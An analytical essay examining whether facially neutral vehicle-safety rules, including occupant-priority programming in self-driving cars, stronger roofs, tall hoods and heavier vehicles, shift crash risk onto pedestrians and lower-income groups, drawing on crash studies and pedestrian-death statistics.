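# Neutral-seeming safety policies that systematically favor whoever can afford the machine

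## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Safety rules for machines seldom mention money. A law that requires seat belts, for example, applies to every car, cheap or expensive. Lawyers call such a rule facially neutral, meaning that its wording treats everyone alike, whatever its effects. Writers on the ethics of self-driving cars have argued since at least 2017 that neutral wording can mislead, because a safety feature protects whoever can pay to use the machine, while the people around it may get less protection or even face more danger than before. The same complaint can arise about AI systems that act for paying customers. Road traffic is the natural place to test the complaint because the harm is physical and governments record deaths.

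Suppose a woman is crossing a two-lane street at dusk. A self-driving car is approaching with one passenger in it and a truck close behind. The developer has instructed the car's software to "keep the passengers safe." If the car brakes hard, the truck may run into it. If it brakes gently, the woman has less room. The instruction is neutral about who the passenger is. A banker and a cleaner get the same care, and the software needs no data on anyone's income or race. But the instruction is not neutral between people inside the car and people outside it. It protects the woman only to the extent that hitting her would also hurt the passenger, and hitting a pedestrian usually does a passenger little bodily harm, unlike a collision with a truck.

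*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes research software that can already turn plain-language requests such as "Please drive gently, I get carsick easily" into driving. For each move open to the car, the software predicts two seconds of traffic and works out whether the car would collide, how close it would come to the vehicles ahead and behind, and what lane and speed it would end up in. In simulated highway merging, these predictions cut the collision rate from 26.0 to 2.4 percent, which also protects people in other vehicles. But the software does not check whether the car's swerve would cause two other vehicles to crash. It refuses explicit requests to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law, but would presumably accept "Keep the passengers safe", which contains no such request.

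The omission matters more the more the car's risks differ from other people's. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a study of the software that chooses a car's path and speed, compared risk from the automated car's point of view with risk from other road users' point of view and found that the two generally differ. Company statements tend to obscure this difference. John Krafcik, as chief executive of the self-driving company Waymo, called safety its "overwhelming, number-one priority." Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, agree that safety should be a priority and ask whose safety such statements cover. An occupant is anyone inside the vehicle, whether owner, driver or paying passenger. A person outside is anyone the machine can harm who is not using it, such as a pedestrian,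 a cyclist or someone in another car.

A self-driving car has hardware and software that can together do all the driving for sustained periods; *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, defines automated driving similarly. A pedestrian detector is the part of the software that identifies people in data from cameras and other sensors, so that the car can slow down or steer around them. An AI system acts for a principal when it carries out a task for a person or organization and pursues that party's goals in doing so. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where the system does what its principal wants regardless of how that affects others, from social alignment, where it also gives due weight to the interests of everyone it affects. A car that followed "keep the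 passengers safe" to the letter would be directly aligned with its passengers but might be badly aligned socially.

### The argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs as follows.

1. The rule's wording treats everyone alike.
2. The protection it gives users raises the risk to people outside.
3. Being a user depends on money.
4. People outside differ from users in class, race, age or disability.

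Therefore the rule systematically favors those who can afford the machine.

The closest published version of the claim is business ethicist Brian Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020). Berkey expects self-driving cars to be a luxury for some time. He argues that if manufacturers program them to put their occupants first, the risk in unavoidable crashes will shift to people in ordinary cars, who will mostly be less well off. His argument addresses wealth but not race, age or disability. It deals mainly with people in other vehicles and treats pedestrians only briefly.

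Beale (2017) had already made a looser version of the claim in *Do Self-Driving Cars Reinforce Socioeconomic Inequality?*, a student opinion piece. Starting from a Mercedes-Benz manager's remark about saving the person in the car, Beale concluded that such cars would sacrifice other people's safety and that those who could afford them would be safer than those who could not. The second conclusion could be true without the first, because buyers could become safer than everyone else without anyone outside the car being in more danger than before, so premise 2 needs its own evidence.

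Premises 3 and 4 are also easy to confuse. Premise 3 is about the price of access to the car, while premise 4 is about who is on the street when it passes. The price doesn't determine who is on the street, because people who own expensive cars also walk. In a wealthy shopping district, the pedestrians may be as rich as the drivers.

"Systematically" means that the effect runs in the same direction each time the rule applies. This doesn't require intent, since an engineer who wishes pedestrians well can still write a rule that shifts the odds against them on every trip. Nearly all trips end without a crash, but the small change in the odds repeats on each one. By contrast, a car programmed to do the least total harm will sometimes spare its passenger and sometimes the people outside, depending on who is where. Berkey points out that hardly anyone can predict which position they will be in,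 so this programming tends to spread the risk evenly before any crash happens. (His exception is someone who regularly travels a particular road in only one direction, the one in which the programming puts them at greater risk.) Under occupant priority, the policy of protecting a vehicle's occupants first whenever their safety conflicts with that of others, the risk never evens out in this way.

The conclusion is a factual claim about who gains. Calling that result unjust requires a further premise about what people owe one another on the road. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) treats the way a vehicle distributes risk as an ethical choice that should take account of vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. The woman crossing the street has no vehicle to protect her, had little choice about the risk, and was never asked about the car's instructions.

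### Shared gain, private gain and risk transfer

Premise 2 depends on whether two risks rise or fall. Let *U* be the change in risk to users and *P* the change in risk to people outside, where a negative value means the risk falls.

- Shared gain: *U* < 0 and *P* < 0. Risk falls for users and for people outside.
- Private gain: *U* < 0 and *P* = 0. Risk falls for users and stays as it was for people outside.
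- Risk transfer: *U* < 0 and *P* > 0. Risk falls for users and rises for people outside.

Better brakes are a shared gain, because a car that stops sooner is less likely to hit a tree and hurt its driver, or to hit a cyclist. Side airbags are a private gain, because they cushion an occupant when another vehicle strikes the door but do not affect a pedestrian in front of the bumper. Extra weight on an already heavy pickup truck is a risk transfer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, reports crash research on this in *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025). Among pickups above the average vehicle weight of 4,000 pounds, each additional 500 pounds was associated with at most one fewer driver death per million registered vehicle years (one vehicle registered for one year) and seven more in the cars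 they crashed with.

That is a poor trade-off even before considering fairness. The same research also found a risk transfer that few people would object to. For cars lighter than average, 500 extra pounds was associated with 17 fewer driver deaths and at most about one more death in the other car. *P* has the same sign here as for the heavy pickups, but its size is very different, so finding a risk transfer raises the question of fairness without settling it. For cars heavier than average, added weight was associated with two more deaths on each side. The IIHS comparison covers only vehicles, so it leaves out pedestrians, for whom hood height and the blind zone (the area around a vehicle that the driver cannot see directly) also matter.

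The term "risk transfer" comes from John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who edited the 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, about policies that reduce one danger and create another. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, gives their definition as a new risk of the same type as the old one but falling on a different population. Graham and Wiener thought regulators were especially likely to overlook risks to people outside their jurisdiction, who have an "omitted voice" in the decision. Manufacturers also seem likely to overlook risks to pedestrians, who, unlike dissatisfied passengers, can't respond by buying from someone else.

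Whether a policy counts as a shared gain or a transfer of risk also depends on the baseline. A self-driving car that puts its occupants first might endanger pedestrians less than today's human drivers do, but more than the same car would with even-handed programming. It would be a shared gain compared with today's traffic and a transfer of risk compared with the even-handed program. Both descriptions are correct, so someone who doesn't state the baseline can pick whichever suits them. Bonnefon and colleagues choose a benchmark based on conventional driving and apply it separately to each new model or software update, so that a company cannot offset a dangerous version with the good average of its fleet.

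### One hundred saved and thirty lost

In an invented example, a new rule on car design saves the lives of 100 occupants a year but causes 30 more deaths a year among people outside the car. The rule saves 70 lives a year on balance, but it is still a risk transfer because it lowers the risk to occupants and raises the risk to people outside. It would still be a risk transfer if it saved 1,000 occupants.

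A rule that saves 100 occupants and causes 30 deaths outside the vehicle saves 70 lives on net, but it transfers risk to the people outside. A rule that saves 70 occupants and causes no deaths outside has the same net total without a transfer. A rule that saves 100 occupants and causes 130 deaths outside transfers risk and loses 30 lives on net. Because neither the total nor the transfer can be inferred from the other, Bonnefon and colleagues set separate requirements. Automated vehicles must not increase physical harm overall, and no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, may end up at greater risk than under the benchmark. The first rule meets the requirement on overall harm and fails the one on categories.

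Death counts also don't show how concentrated the risk is. Suppose the invented rule affects a million occupants and 100,000 people outside. Each occupant's yearly risk of death falls by 1 in 10,000, while each outside person's rises by 3 in 10,000. Suppose instead that the same million people do all the driving and walking, each doing an equal share of both. Then everyone's risk falls by 70 in a million, and it is hard to see who has a complaint. The transfer of risk becomes a problem of fairness when some people are mostly or always on the outside, which premises 3 and 4 are meant to establish.

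Airbags are a real case with similar arithmetic. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998; "iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment) cites 1997 federal figures showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The children were occupants, so the risk shifted within the car, but regulators faced the same choice of whether saving about five lives for each child killed was good enough.

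Wiener pictures the options as points on a frontier. With a given technology, engineers can weaken the airbag, which kills fewer children but saves fewer adults, or strengthen it, which does the opposite. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat moves the whole frontier outward and protects both groups. The existence of a transfer therefore does not show that it was unavoidable. To judge that, we need to know whether a better design was available and what it would have cost.

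### What survives if a premise fails

If premise 1 fails, the rule favors buyers openly and nobody needs an argument to show it. The other failures leave more behind.

Even if premise 2 is false and people outside are no worse off, those who can pay may still get more safety than those who cannot. Berkey considers the objection that self-driving cars will lower everyone's risk, but buyers may refuse cars that do not put them first, so insisting on fairness could deprive everyone of the benefit. He concedes that society should accept unequal gains if the only alternative is no gains. He doubts that it is, since manufacturers could explain to buyers how much safer the cars are even without special priority. He does not think a gain for everyone is enough justification as long as some alternative would do as much good in total and spread it more fairly. This complaint is serious, but it is about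 inequality rather than anyone being put in danger, and it depends on a guess about what buyers would accept.

If premise 3 is false, and using the machine costs no more than doing without it, the rule favors users over everyone else, regardless of wealth. Berkey accepts that occupants of self-driving cars could then legitimately claim some priority over people who still drove ordinary cars, because those drivers would be choosing to impose more risk than necessary. But pedestrians don't endanger others just by using the road, and Berkey finds it plausible that the people who create the danger should bear more of it. Pedestrians could therefore still object to the rule, though not on grounds of wealth.

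Premise 4 could fail while the others hold. The people outside might be no poorer or older than the occupants, and no different in race or disability. Risk would still move from people who had paid to people who had not, and each person harmed could object on their own account. But the claim about groups would fail, and so would any case for disparate impact, the legal term for a heavier burden on one group from a facially neutral rule. Berkey separates these points with a hypothetical case. He imagines self-driving cars that have 70 percent fewer accidents than ordinary ones, and crashes between the two kinds in which the occupants of ordinary cars die five times as often. He finds this objectionable if the programming is the main cause and fairer programming would not have increased total deaths and injuries. He then adds that the people in the self-driving cars have six-figure incomes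 and the others earn less than average, which he thinks makes the wrong even clearer.

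## Vehicle design and the risk to people outside

Ordinary cars offer a test of premise 2, the claim that protecting users raises the risk to people outside. In April 2009, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, ordered manufacturers to build stronger roofs. More than 10,000 people a year were dying in rollovers. Some of them were wearing seat belts but died because the roof caved in on their head or neck.

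In the test, a machine slowly presses a rigid plate against one side of the roof and then the other. The required load depends on the vehicle's weight rating, the most it may weigh when fully loaded. If the rating is 6,000 pounds or less, the roof must withstand three times the vehicle's unloaded weight, twice what the old standard demanded. Vehicles rated between 6,000 and 10,000 pounds, which the old standard did not cover, must withstand one and a half times their unloaded weight. The roof may give way only a limited distance and must leave space for an occupant's head.

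NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Roof Crush Resistance; Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2009) estimates that the rule would prevent 135 deaths and 1,065 injuries each year. That is a small share of the 10,000 rollover deaths because a stronger roof does not help most of the people who die in rollovers. More than half of them are partly or fully ejected from the vehicle, and NHTSA judged roof strength relevant to only about 667 of the deaths.

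### Thicker pillars

The front of the roof rests on the A-pillars, the posts on either side of the windshield. The rule sets a required strength and lets manufacturers meet it with thicker posts, better steel or a different shape. Many chose thicker posts, according to *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6*, a Carscoops article about a June 2026 New York Times analysis.

Manufacturers describe the same pressure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed five carmakers and five truck makers for *Pedestrian and Cyclist Safety* (2026). All ten said that A-pillars can create blind zones. Four of the carmakers said that pillars had grown along with vehicles, because a larger vehicle needs larger pillars to meet the federal standards that protect occupants. Companies have a motive to say this, since it shifts the blame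 for poor visibility to the regulator. But *Vehicles with Big Blind Zones Spell Danger to Pedestrians during Left Turns*, from the insurer-funded IIHS, also links thick pillars to strong roofs, and insurers have no obvious reason to make excuses for carmakers.

Still, the 2009 rule can't account for all of the growth. It probably thickened many pillars, but vehicles were getting bigger anyway. Full-size pickups such as the Chevrolet Silverado generally have weight ratings above 6,000 pounds, so the rule requires their roofs to hold one and a half times their weight, not three times. Yet according to Carscoops, the Times analysis found that the Silverado's blind zone had nearly doubled over about two decades. American pedestrian deaths had also been climbing since 2009, before the new standard began to apply to lighter vehicles in September 2012 and to heavier ones in 2016.

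A pillar hides more than its width suggests because it is so close to the driver's eyes. If it is 10 centimeters wide and 70 centimeters away, it blocks one eye's view of a strip 1.4 meters wide at a distance of 10 meters. With both eyes open, the strip shrinks to a little over half a meter, which is still enough to cover a person.

On a straight road, a person hidden behind the windshield pillar usually comes back into view soon as the car moves forward. In a left turn, the person may stay hidden. The car's forward motion shifts someone ahead and to the left toward the side window in the driver's view, while its leftward rotation shifts them toward the middle of the windshield. A pedestrian who steps off the curb on the driver's left and walks across adds to the second shift. If the shifts nearly cancel, the pedestrian stays behind the pillar while the car and the pedestrian approach the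 same spot.

*Vehicle blind zones and pedestrian safety at intersections* (Jagtap and Jermakian, 2025) used blind-zone data from 20 vehicles to simulate how long pedestrians are hidden from turning drivers. In left turns, pedestrians approaching from the driver's side were hidden for an average of 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for those from the other side. At 20 kilometers an hour, one of the simulated speeds, a car travels about 9.5 meters in 1.7 seconds. The total area of the blind zone did not predict how long a pedestrian stayed hidden. The size of the pillar and the path of the turn also matter, so two vehicles with equally large blind zones may pose different risks.

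### Blind zones in real crashes

The best evidence that drivers hit pedestrians hidden by their vehicles comes from IIHS. Its researchers photographed the view from the driver's seat of 168 vehicles and calculated how much of it the vehicle blocked. They called a driver-side blind zone large if it covered more than 30 percent of the area to the front and left, and small if it covered less than 20 percent. They then examined nearly 4,500 police-reported crashes in seven states. Compared with small blind zones, large ones were associated with a 70 percent higher risk of hitting a pedestrian in a left turn, and medium ones with a 59 percent higher risk.

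Nobody knows how often each of these vehicles passed a pedestrian without hitting one, so the researchers used crashes in which the vehicle was going straight as a substitute for exposure. If vehicles with small blind zones hit 20 people in left turns for every 100 they hit going straight, a 70 percent increase means that vehicles with large blind zones hit 34 for every 100. The comparison works if blind zones have little effect on straight-ahead crashes. If they also cause some of those, the 70 percent is too low.

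The journal version, *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles* (Hu and Cicchino, 2026), gives slightly higher figures of 75 percent for large blind zones and 62 percent for medium ones. A narrow view through the windshield raised the odds by about 50 percent. The odds were 35 percent higher when the nearest visible point on the ground was more than 9 meters away than when it was within 6 meters. None of these measurements had a significant effect on right turns. This is some evidence that the results reflect visibility and not just careless people buying vehicles with thick pillars, since careless drivers are presumably careless when turning right too.

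Pillars can create dangerous blind zones in cheap sedans as well as in big vehicles. IIHS found that for a driver 5 feet 9 inches tall, ordinary cars had the largest driver-side blind zones on average and pickups the smallest. For a driver 4 feet 11 inches tall, SUVs and pickups had the largest. At both heights, SUVs and pickups tended to give a narrower view ahead and hide more of the ground in front.

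Blind zones seem to have grown. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) describes a study in which researchers at the federal Department of Transportation mapped the blind zones of every major redesign of six popular models between 1997 and 2023, including the Honda Accord and the Ford F-150. SUVs and pickups showed the largest increases, according to GAO. American pedestrian deaths rose 37 percent over the same period, but this is weak evidence that larger blind zones caused the rise, partly because the blind-zone data cover only six models.

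### What GAO's odds measure

GAO had no blind-zone measurements for the whole fleet, so it used turning as a stand-in. It analyzed fatal pedestrian crashes at or near intersections from 2016 to 2023. For each vehicle type, it compared the ratio of turning crashes to straight-ahead crashes with the same ratio for cars, adjusting for factors such as weather and time of day. The odds that the vehicle was turning were more than twice as high for SUVs and vans as for cars, and 16 times as high for heavy trucks (the report's summary gives "at least 12", probably the low end of the margin of error). Right turns stood out for heavy trucks. An earlier IIHS study of left turns found a similar pattern. Work Truck's *Size Matters* (2022) reports odds about twice those of cars for SUVs, nearly three times for vans and nearly four times for pickups.

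Among pedestrians who were killed, the odds that the vehicle had been turning were more than twice as high for those 16 or younger as for those aged 17 to 50, and about three and a half times as high for those over 50. The odds were also more than twice as high for women as for men. Children and many women are short, which makes them harder to see from a high seat.

These numbers compare deaths in turns with deaths going straight for each type of vehicle, so they don't show that an SUV is twice as likely as a car to kill someone in a turn. Suppose cars kill 10 people while turning and 100 while going straight, and the same number of SUVs, driven just as far, kill 10 while turning and 50 while going straight. The SUVs' odds of turning rather than going straight in a fatal crash are twice the cars', even though they kill the same number of people in turns and half as many going straight. GAO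 warns that its results can't be used to compare how likely each type of vehicle is to be in a fatal crash.

Another problem is that the data contain only deaths. Turning vehicles move slowly, and a pedestrian often survives a slow collision with a low car. *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) cites a Maryland study in which the extra danger from light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans) was most pronounced at lower speeds. A tall front end could therefore raise the number of deaths in turns even if every driver saw equally well. The pedestrian figures also have other possible explanations. Older people may be slower to get out of the way. In Tyndall's data, women are hit at an average of 19 miles an hour and men at 25, so they seem to be walking in different places or at different times. The IIHS study of 168 vehicles is better evidence about visibility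 because it measured blind zones directly instead of relying on deaths.

### How much of this was avoidable

One carmaker told GAO that new high-strength materials have let it keep its pillars fairly narrow while its vehicles grew. Another puts a small window between the pillar and the side mirror on every model it sells in the United States. The Times measurements also suggest that designers had a choice. The Silverado's blind zone nearly doubled, while the F-150's grew by about 25 percent, according to Carscoops, though the two trucks are direct competitors under the same law.

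For a given material and shape, a stronger roof does mean a worse view for the driver, but better steel eases this conflict, much as Wiener's smart airbag eased the conflict between protecting adults and protecting children. Each step from the roof test to the left-turn crash is plausible, and some are well measured, but none of these studies estimates how many pedestrians died because a pillar thickened by the rule hid them from the driver. The size of the transfer of risk is therefore unknown and can't be compared with the 135 occupants NHTSA expected the rule to save.

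### Where the front end strikes

Pillars affect whether a vehicle hits someone. The front end affects what happens next, and here the evidence is stronger.

A typical sedan's hood begins less than 30 inches above the ground, so the car strikes an adult's legs, well below the center of gravity. The bumper pushes the legs forward, the upper body tips toward the car, and the person rolls onto the hood, which can bend and soften the blow. A current pickup's hood averages about 45 inches high, roughly chest height for many people. The truck strikes above the center of gravity, so the person doesn't roll onto the hood. Instead, the truck pushes them forward and down onto the road, and may then drive over them.

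*Vehicle front-end geometry and in-depth pedestrian injury outcomes* (Monfort, Hu and Mueller, 2024) examined detailed reconstructions of 121 crashes. Vehicles with high, blunt front ends did more damage to pedestrians' torsos and hips and tended to throw them forward. *Higher point of impact makes SUV crashes more dangerous for cyclists* (IIHS, 2023) reports that cyclists' injuries from hitting the ground were more than twice as common in crashes with SUVs as in crashes with cars.

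In *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024) analyzed 17,897 police-reported crashes, each between one passenger vehicle and one pedestrian. They measured the shape of 2,958 vehicle models from side-on photographs. Compared with a low, sloped front, a tall, blunt one raised the pedestrian's risk of death by 44 percent and a tall, sloped one by 45 percent, so sloping a tall front seems not to help. A blunt front of medium height raised the risk by 26 percent. Hood length made no significant difference. A long hood protects occupants by giving the car room to crumple in a frontal crash, so a designer can apparently lower the hood to protect pedestrians without giving up that room.

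Tyndall, an economist at the University of Hawaii, set out to measure height alone. He started with 13,783 American crashes from 2016 to 2021, again with one vehicle and one pedestrian each. American crash records don't include vehicle dimensions, so he took them from a Canadian government database. That database doesn't list hood height either, and he used the height of the bottom edge of the front side window instead. He then compared crashes at similar speeds, on streets with similar limits, in similar light and weather, and with pedestrians and drivers of similar age and sex. Each additional 10 centimeters raised the risk of death by 22 percent. (Strictly, the 22 percent applies to the odds. For a pedestrian with the sample's average 9.1 percent chance of dying, it means a chance of about 10.9 percent.)

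When he put vehicle weight, body type and height into the same calculation, height was the only one of the three that remained a significant predictor. Its effect was 19 percent for men, 31 percent for women and 81 percent for children. The figure for children rests on only 411 crashes and could plausibly be anything from about 20 to 170 percent. One weakness is that the study excluded three quarters of the original crashes, mostly because the speed or vehicle model wasn't recorded, and the crashes that remained were more often fatal. Among light trucks alone, the effect of height was 19 percent and not statistically significant.

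### Two estimates that differ by half

The Times analysis combined the same federal crash sample, extended to 2024, with commercial data on hood heights. It found that each additional inch of hood height raised the odds of death by 2.8 percent, as quoted in beSpacific's *New Study Shows That Tall Hoods Cause Hundreds of Deaths Per Year*. Compounded over 10 centimeters (3.94 inches), that is an increase of about 11.5 percent, roughly half of Tyndall's figure.

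Part of the gap probably comes from measuring different parts of the vehicle. Tyndall used the height of the window edge, which is 106 centimeters on the average car and 136 on the average pickup, a difference of 30 centimeters. Hood height differs more, from 30 inches on a sedan to 45 on a pickup, or 38 centimeters. If a pickup's extra danger is the same under either measure, each centimeter of hood height must add less risk. Tyndall's estimate makes the odds of death about 83 percent higher for a pickup than for a car. Spread over 15 inches of hood height, that would be 4.1 percent per inch, while converting his figure directly gives 5.2 percent. The choice of measurement therefore accounts for a bit less than half of the gap.

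Speed could explain some more of the gap between Tyndall's estimate and the Times figure. The light trucks in Tyndall's sample hit pedestrians at slightly lower speeds than the cars did, and when he stopped adjusting for speed, the effect of size fell by about 15 percent. If the Times didn't adjust for speed, its figure would be lower for the same reason. Chance might explain the whole difference, since Tyndall's margin of error, about 11 to 34 percent per 10 centimeters, just includes the Times figure. The lower estimate is safer to rely on because it draws on three more years of crashes.

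Times analysts estimated that 3,077 more pedestrians would have survived from 2016 to 2024 if every hood had been 3 inches lower, and 2,624 more if hoods had been as high as they were in 2002. Carscoops puts the toll at roughly 200 to 400 deaths a year. Tyndall estimates 749 to 1,179 deaths a year, but for a far bigger change, replacing every pickup, SUV and van with a car.

### Is a tall hood a form of protection?

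These deaths support premise 2 only if the tall hood protects someone, and it is not clear that it does. One carmaker told GAO that the hood of an SUV or pickup has to be long enough to cover a larger engine and that it absorbs energy in a crash, but these are reasons to make the hood long rather than tall. Its height depends partly on what sits underneath and probably partly on looks. About a third of the light trucks in Tyndall's sample had front ends below 1.25 meters, so a truck can be useful without a tall front end.

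A rule meant to protect occupants pushed designers toward thick pillars, which hide pedestrians. The tall hood is a different case. Federal rules set demanding tests for occupant safety, but Tyndall notes that no American rule tested what a vehicle does to a pedestrian it hits, so manufacturers were free to raise the hood. Both designs harmed people outside the vehicle, but only the pillar fits the premise as written. The hood fits a looser version, in which rules that cover only occupants let the risk to everyone else rise.

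### Weight and the arms race

In a crash between two vehicles, extra weight in one protects its occupants by shifting risk to the people in the other. If the vehicles collide head-on and crumple together, the lighter one undergoes the larger change in speed. For example, if a 4,000-pound vehicle and a 3,000-pound car close at 70 miles an hour, the car's speed changes by 40 miles an hour and the heavier vehicle's by 30. If the heavier vehicle weighed 6,000 pounds instead, the changes would be about 47 and 23, so the added weight would reduce its own change in speed by about 7 miles an hour and increase the car's by the same amount.

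Vehicle weight matters much less for pedestrians, because any car already outweighs a person many times over. In Tyndall's idealized collision, a 2,000-kilogram vehicle traveling at 45 miles an hour sends a 70-kilogram object off at 87 miles an hour. Adding 1,000 kilograms to the vehicle raises that speed to 88.

Economists at first worried about the people inside light cars. In 1989 Robert Crandall and John Graham, who later helped define risk transfer, argued that fuel economy standards would kill motorists by making cars smaller. They largely left out the harm large cars do to others. Michelle White included that harm in a 2004 study of crashes from 1995 to 2001. She estimated that for each life saved when someone switched from a car to a light truck, 4.3 other people died, including drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. In 2014 Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer found that 100 extra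 kilograms on one vehicle raised the chance of a death in the vehicle it struck by about 10 percent. Tyndall, who summarizes this work, notes that White, Anderson and Auffhammer all called the growth of American vehicles an arms race.

Whatever other people drive, each buyer is safer in a bigger vehicle, so everyone buys bigger and the roads become more dangerous for all of them. Pedestrians cannot protect themselves this way, and a family with less money can do so only later, by buying a used SUV.

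White's ratio describes the fleet of the 1990s, and the trade-off between protecting occupants and endangering others has changed since. According to 2025 IIHS research on vehicle weight, extra weight still protects the driver of a light car, but in heavy vehicles it apparently now does little good for the owners and still harms others. That makes shifting the risk onto others harder to defend, but it also gives buyers less reason to insist on the extra weight.

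### Other causes of the rise in deaths

This evidence does not show that vehicle design is the main reason more pedestrians are dying. According to IIHS, yearly pedestrian deaths have risen 78 percent since 2009, an increase of about 3,200, to more than 7,300. The 200 to 400 deaths that the Times analysis attributes to taller hoods are 6 to 12 percent of that increase. Deaths have also risen in crashes with ordinary cars. GAO reports that between 2010 and 2019, pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose 45 percent in crashes with cars, compared with 70 percent in crashes with SUVs.

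Goreham (2026), in *It's Not Big Vehicles Causing Pedestrian Deaths*, blames alcohol. Alcohol surely puts people in front of vehicles and makes drivers slower to stop, but the studies of front ends compare people who have already been hit. Alcohol would explain the difference between tall and low vehicles only if the tall ones hit drunker people or had drunker drivers. Tyndall's results changed little when he adjusted for reported alcohol use, though alcohol appears in only 1.5 percent of his crash records, so many cases must be missing.

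Speed is a more serious rival explanation for pedestrian deaths. In Tyndall's sample, 2 percent of pedestrians died when the vehicle had been traveling below 30 miles an hour, and 25 percent died when it had been going faster. Going from 30 to 40 miles an hour raised the risk of death by 111 percent. By that measure, 10 centimeters of extra height adds less risk than driving 3 miles an hour faster. Wide, straight roads encourage people to drive fast, so narrowing one might save more pedestrians than lowering every hood in the city by a few centimeters. Extra speed also does more harm when the front end is tall, according to an IIHS finding reported in NPR's *Taller vehicles are more dangerous to pedestrians, even at low speeds*.

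Premise 2 can still hold, because it doesn't depend on what drives the national trend. A design that kills 300 people outside the vehicle each year shifts risk onto them whether the yearly total is 4,000 or 7,000. The Times estimate also seems to miss some of the harm, because it starts from crashes that happened and leaves out people who were hit but whom the driver would have seen in time with a thinner pillar or a lower hood.

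### Features that harm nobody

A better objection is that most safety equipment shifts no risk onto anyone else. In the document that announced the roof rule, NHTSA also expected electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, to save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. That is at least 39 times as many as the stronger roofs. Preventing skids very likely protects people outside the car too, since a skidding car can hit a cyclist. Seat belts have saved a great many occupants without making cars more harmful to the pedestrians they hit. The largest gains for occupants came from devices like these, which is evidence against the claim that protecting occupants generally endangers people outside.

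In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel better protected drive faster or less attentively, which offsets some of the protection. He used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the federal safety standards of the 1960s and compared this with how many did. He concluded that the standards had not reduced highway deaths overall, and some of his data suggested that occupants had gained at the expense of pedestrians. If he was right, hardly any safety feature benefits occupants without increasing the risk to others. Even a seat belt shifts some risk to people outside the car, because its wearer drives less carefully.

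Later work has not supported the strong version of Peltzman's argument. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of American seat belt laws found that belt use reduced traffic deaths overall, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers had become more dangerous to others. Peltzman's mechanism may still operate weakly or for particular devices, but it does not seem to cancel the gains.

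The speeds in Tyndall's data also count against Peltzman. Drivers of light trucks, who have more metal around them, hit pedestrians at an average of 21.1 miles an hour, compared with 23.5 for drivers of cars. Tyndall suggests that people in large vehicles may slow down because they know how badly they could hurt someone. But if large vehicles hit more people while turning, as the studies of left turns suggest, their average impact speed would be lower even if their drivers took no extra care.

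## Who is inside the machine and who is outside

Even a design that clearly shifts risk to people outside the machine favors the well-off only if using the machine depends on money (premise 3) and the people outside differ from its users in class, race, age or disability (premise 4). American pedestrian deaths are a good test of premise 4. Premise 3 is harder to check because officials record the age and race of people killed on the road but don't record anyone's income.

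### Who dies on foot

*Dangerous by Design 2026* (Cova, Mathew and Simon, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Smart Growth America, counts 7,080 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2024. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) gives 7,237 for the same year and projects 6,732 for 2025. Its totals are slightly higher because they come from the states, some of which include deaths that occur in parking lots or more than 30 days after a crash.

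From 2020 to 2024, an average of 2.15 per 100,000 Americans died this way each year. The rate was 7.9 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 3.67 for Black Americans, 1.99 for Hispanic Americans, 1.6 for White Americans and 0.87 for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. The Native rate was 3.7 times the national average and about 4.9 times the White rate. The Black rate was 1.7 times the national average and about 2.3 times the White rate.

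In the same report, Cova and colleagues write that Black and Native Americans make up 16 percent of the population and 22 percent of the deaths. But if both groups die at 1.7 times the average rate or more, their share of deaths should be at least 27 percent. Perhaps the population figure includes people of more than one race and the death figure doesn't. The rates and the shares both show that these groups die disproportionately often, but the shares imply a smaller gap.

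The 2026 edition says that people still die at the highest rates in the poorest areas. The income figures usually cited for this claim come from Smart Growth America's *Dangerous by Design 2024* and cover 2018 to 2022. An undated page on the group's website, *The People Most At Risk*, repeats some of them, so they are easy to mistake for new ones. The figures group deaths by the median income of the census tract, a neighborhood of a few thousand people.

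| Median income of the area | Pedestrian deaths per 100,000 residents a year |
|---|---|
| Under $15,000 | 5.23 |
| $15,000 to $24,900 | 4.90 |
| $25,000 to $34,900 | 4.24 |
| $35,000 to $49,900 | 3.34 |
| $50,000 to $74,900 | 2.26 |
| $75,000 to $99,900 | 1.71 |
| Over $100,000 | 1.07 |

The rate falls at every step. Areas below $50,000 had 17 percent of the population and 30 percent of the deaths.

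These are the incomes of places, though, not of victims. If a driver kills a banker in a poor neighborhood, the death counts toward the poor neighborhood, and a poor tract with a busy highway and few residents can have a high rate because of deaths among people passing through. Sorting by place can also make a rich area look more dangerous for its residents than it is. *Who Bears the Risk?*, an analysis of nearly 3,500 Boston ambulance records from 2016 to 2021, looked at where injured pedestrians and cyclists lived. About half of the crashes that hurt residents of neighborhoods of color happened outside their home areas, compared with 35 percent for residents of White neighborhoods. In the wealthier White neighborhoods, a large share of the injured had come from elsewhere. Sorting by place would count the poorer victims among them toward the rich area, so the gradient may understate the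 gap between rich and poor people.

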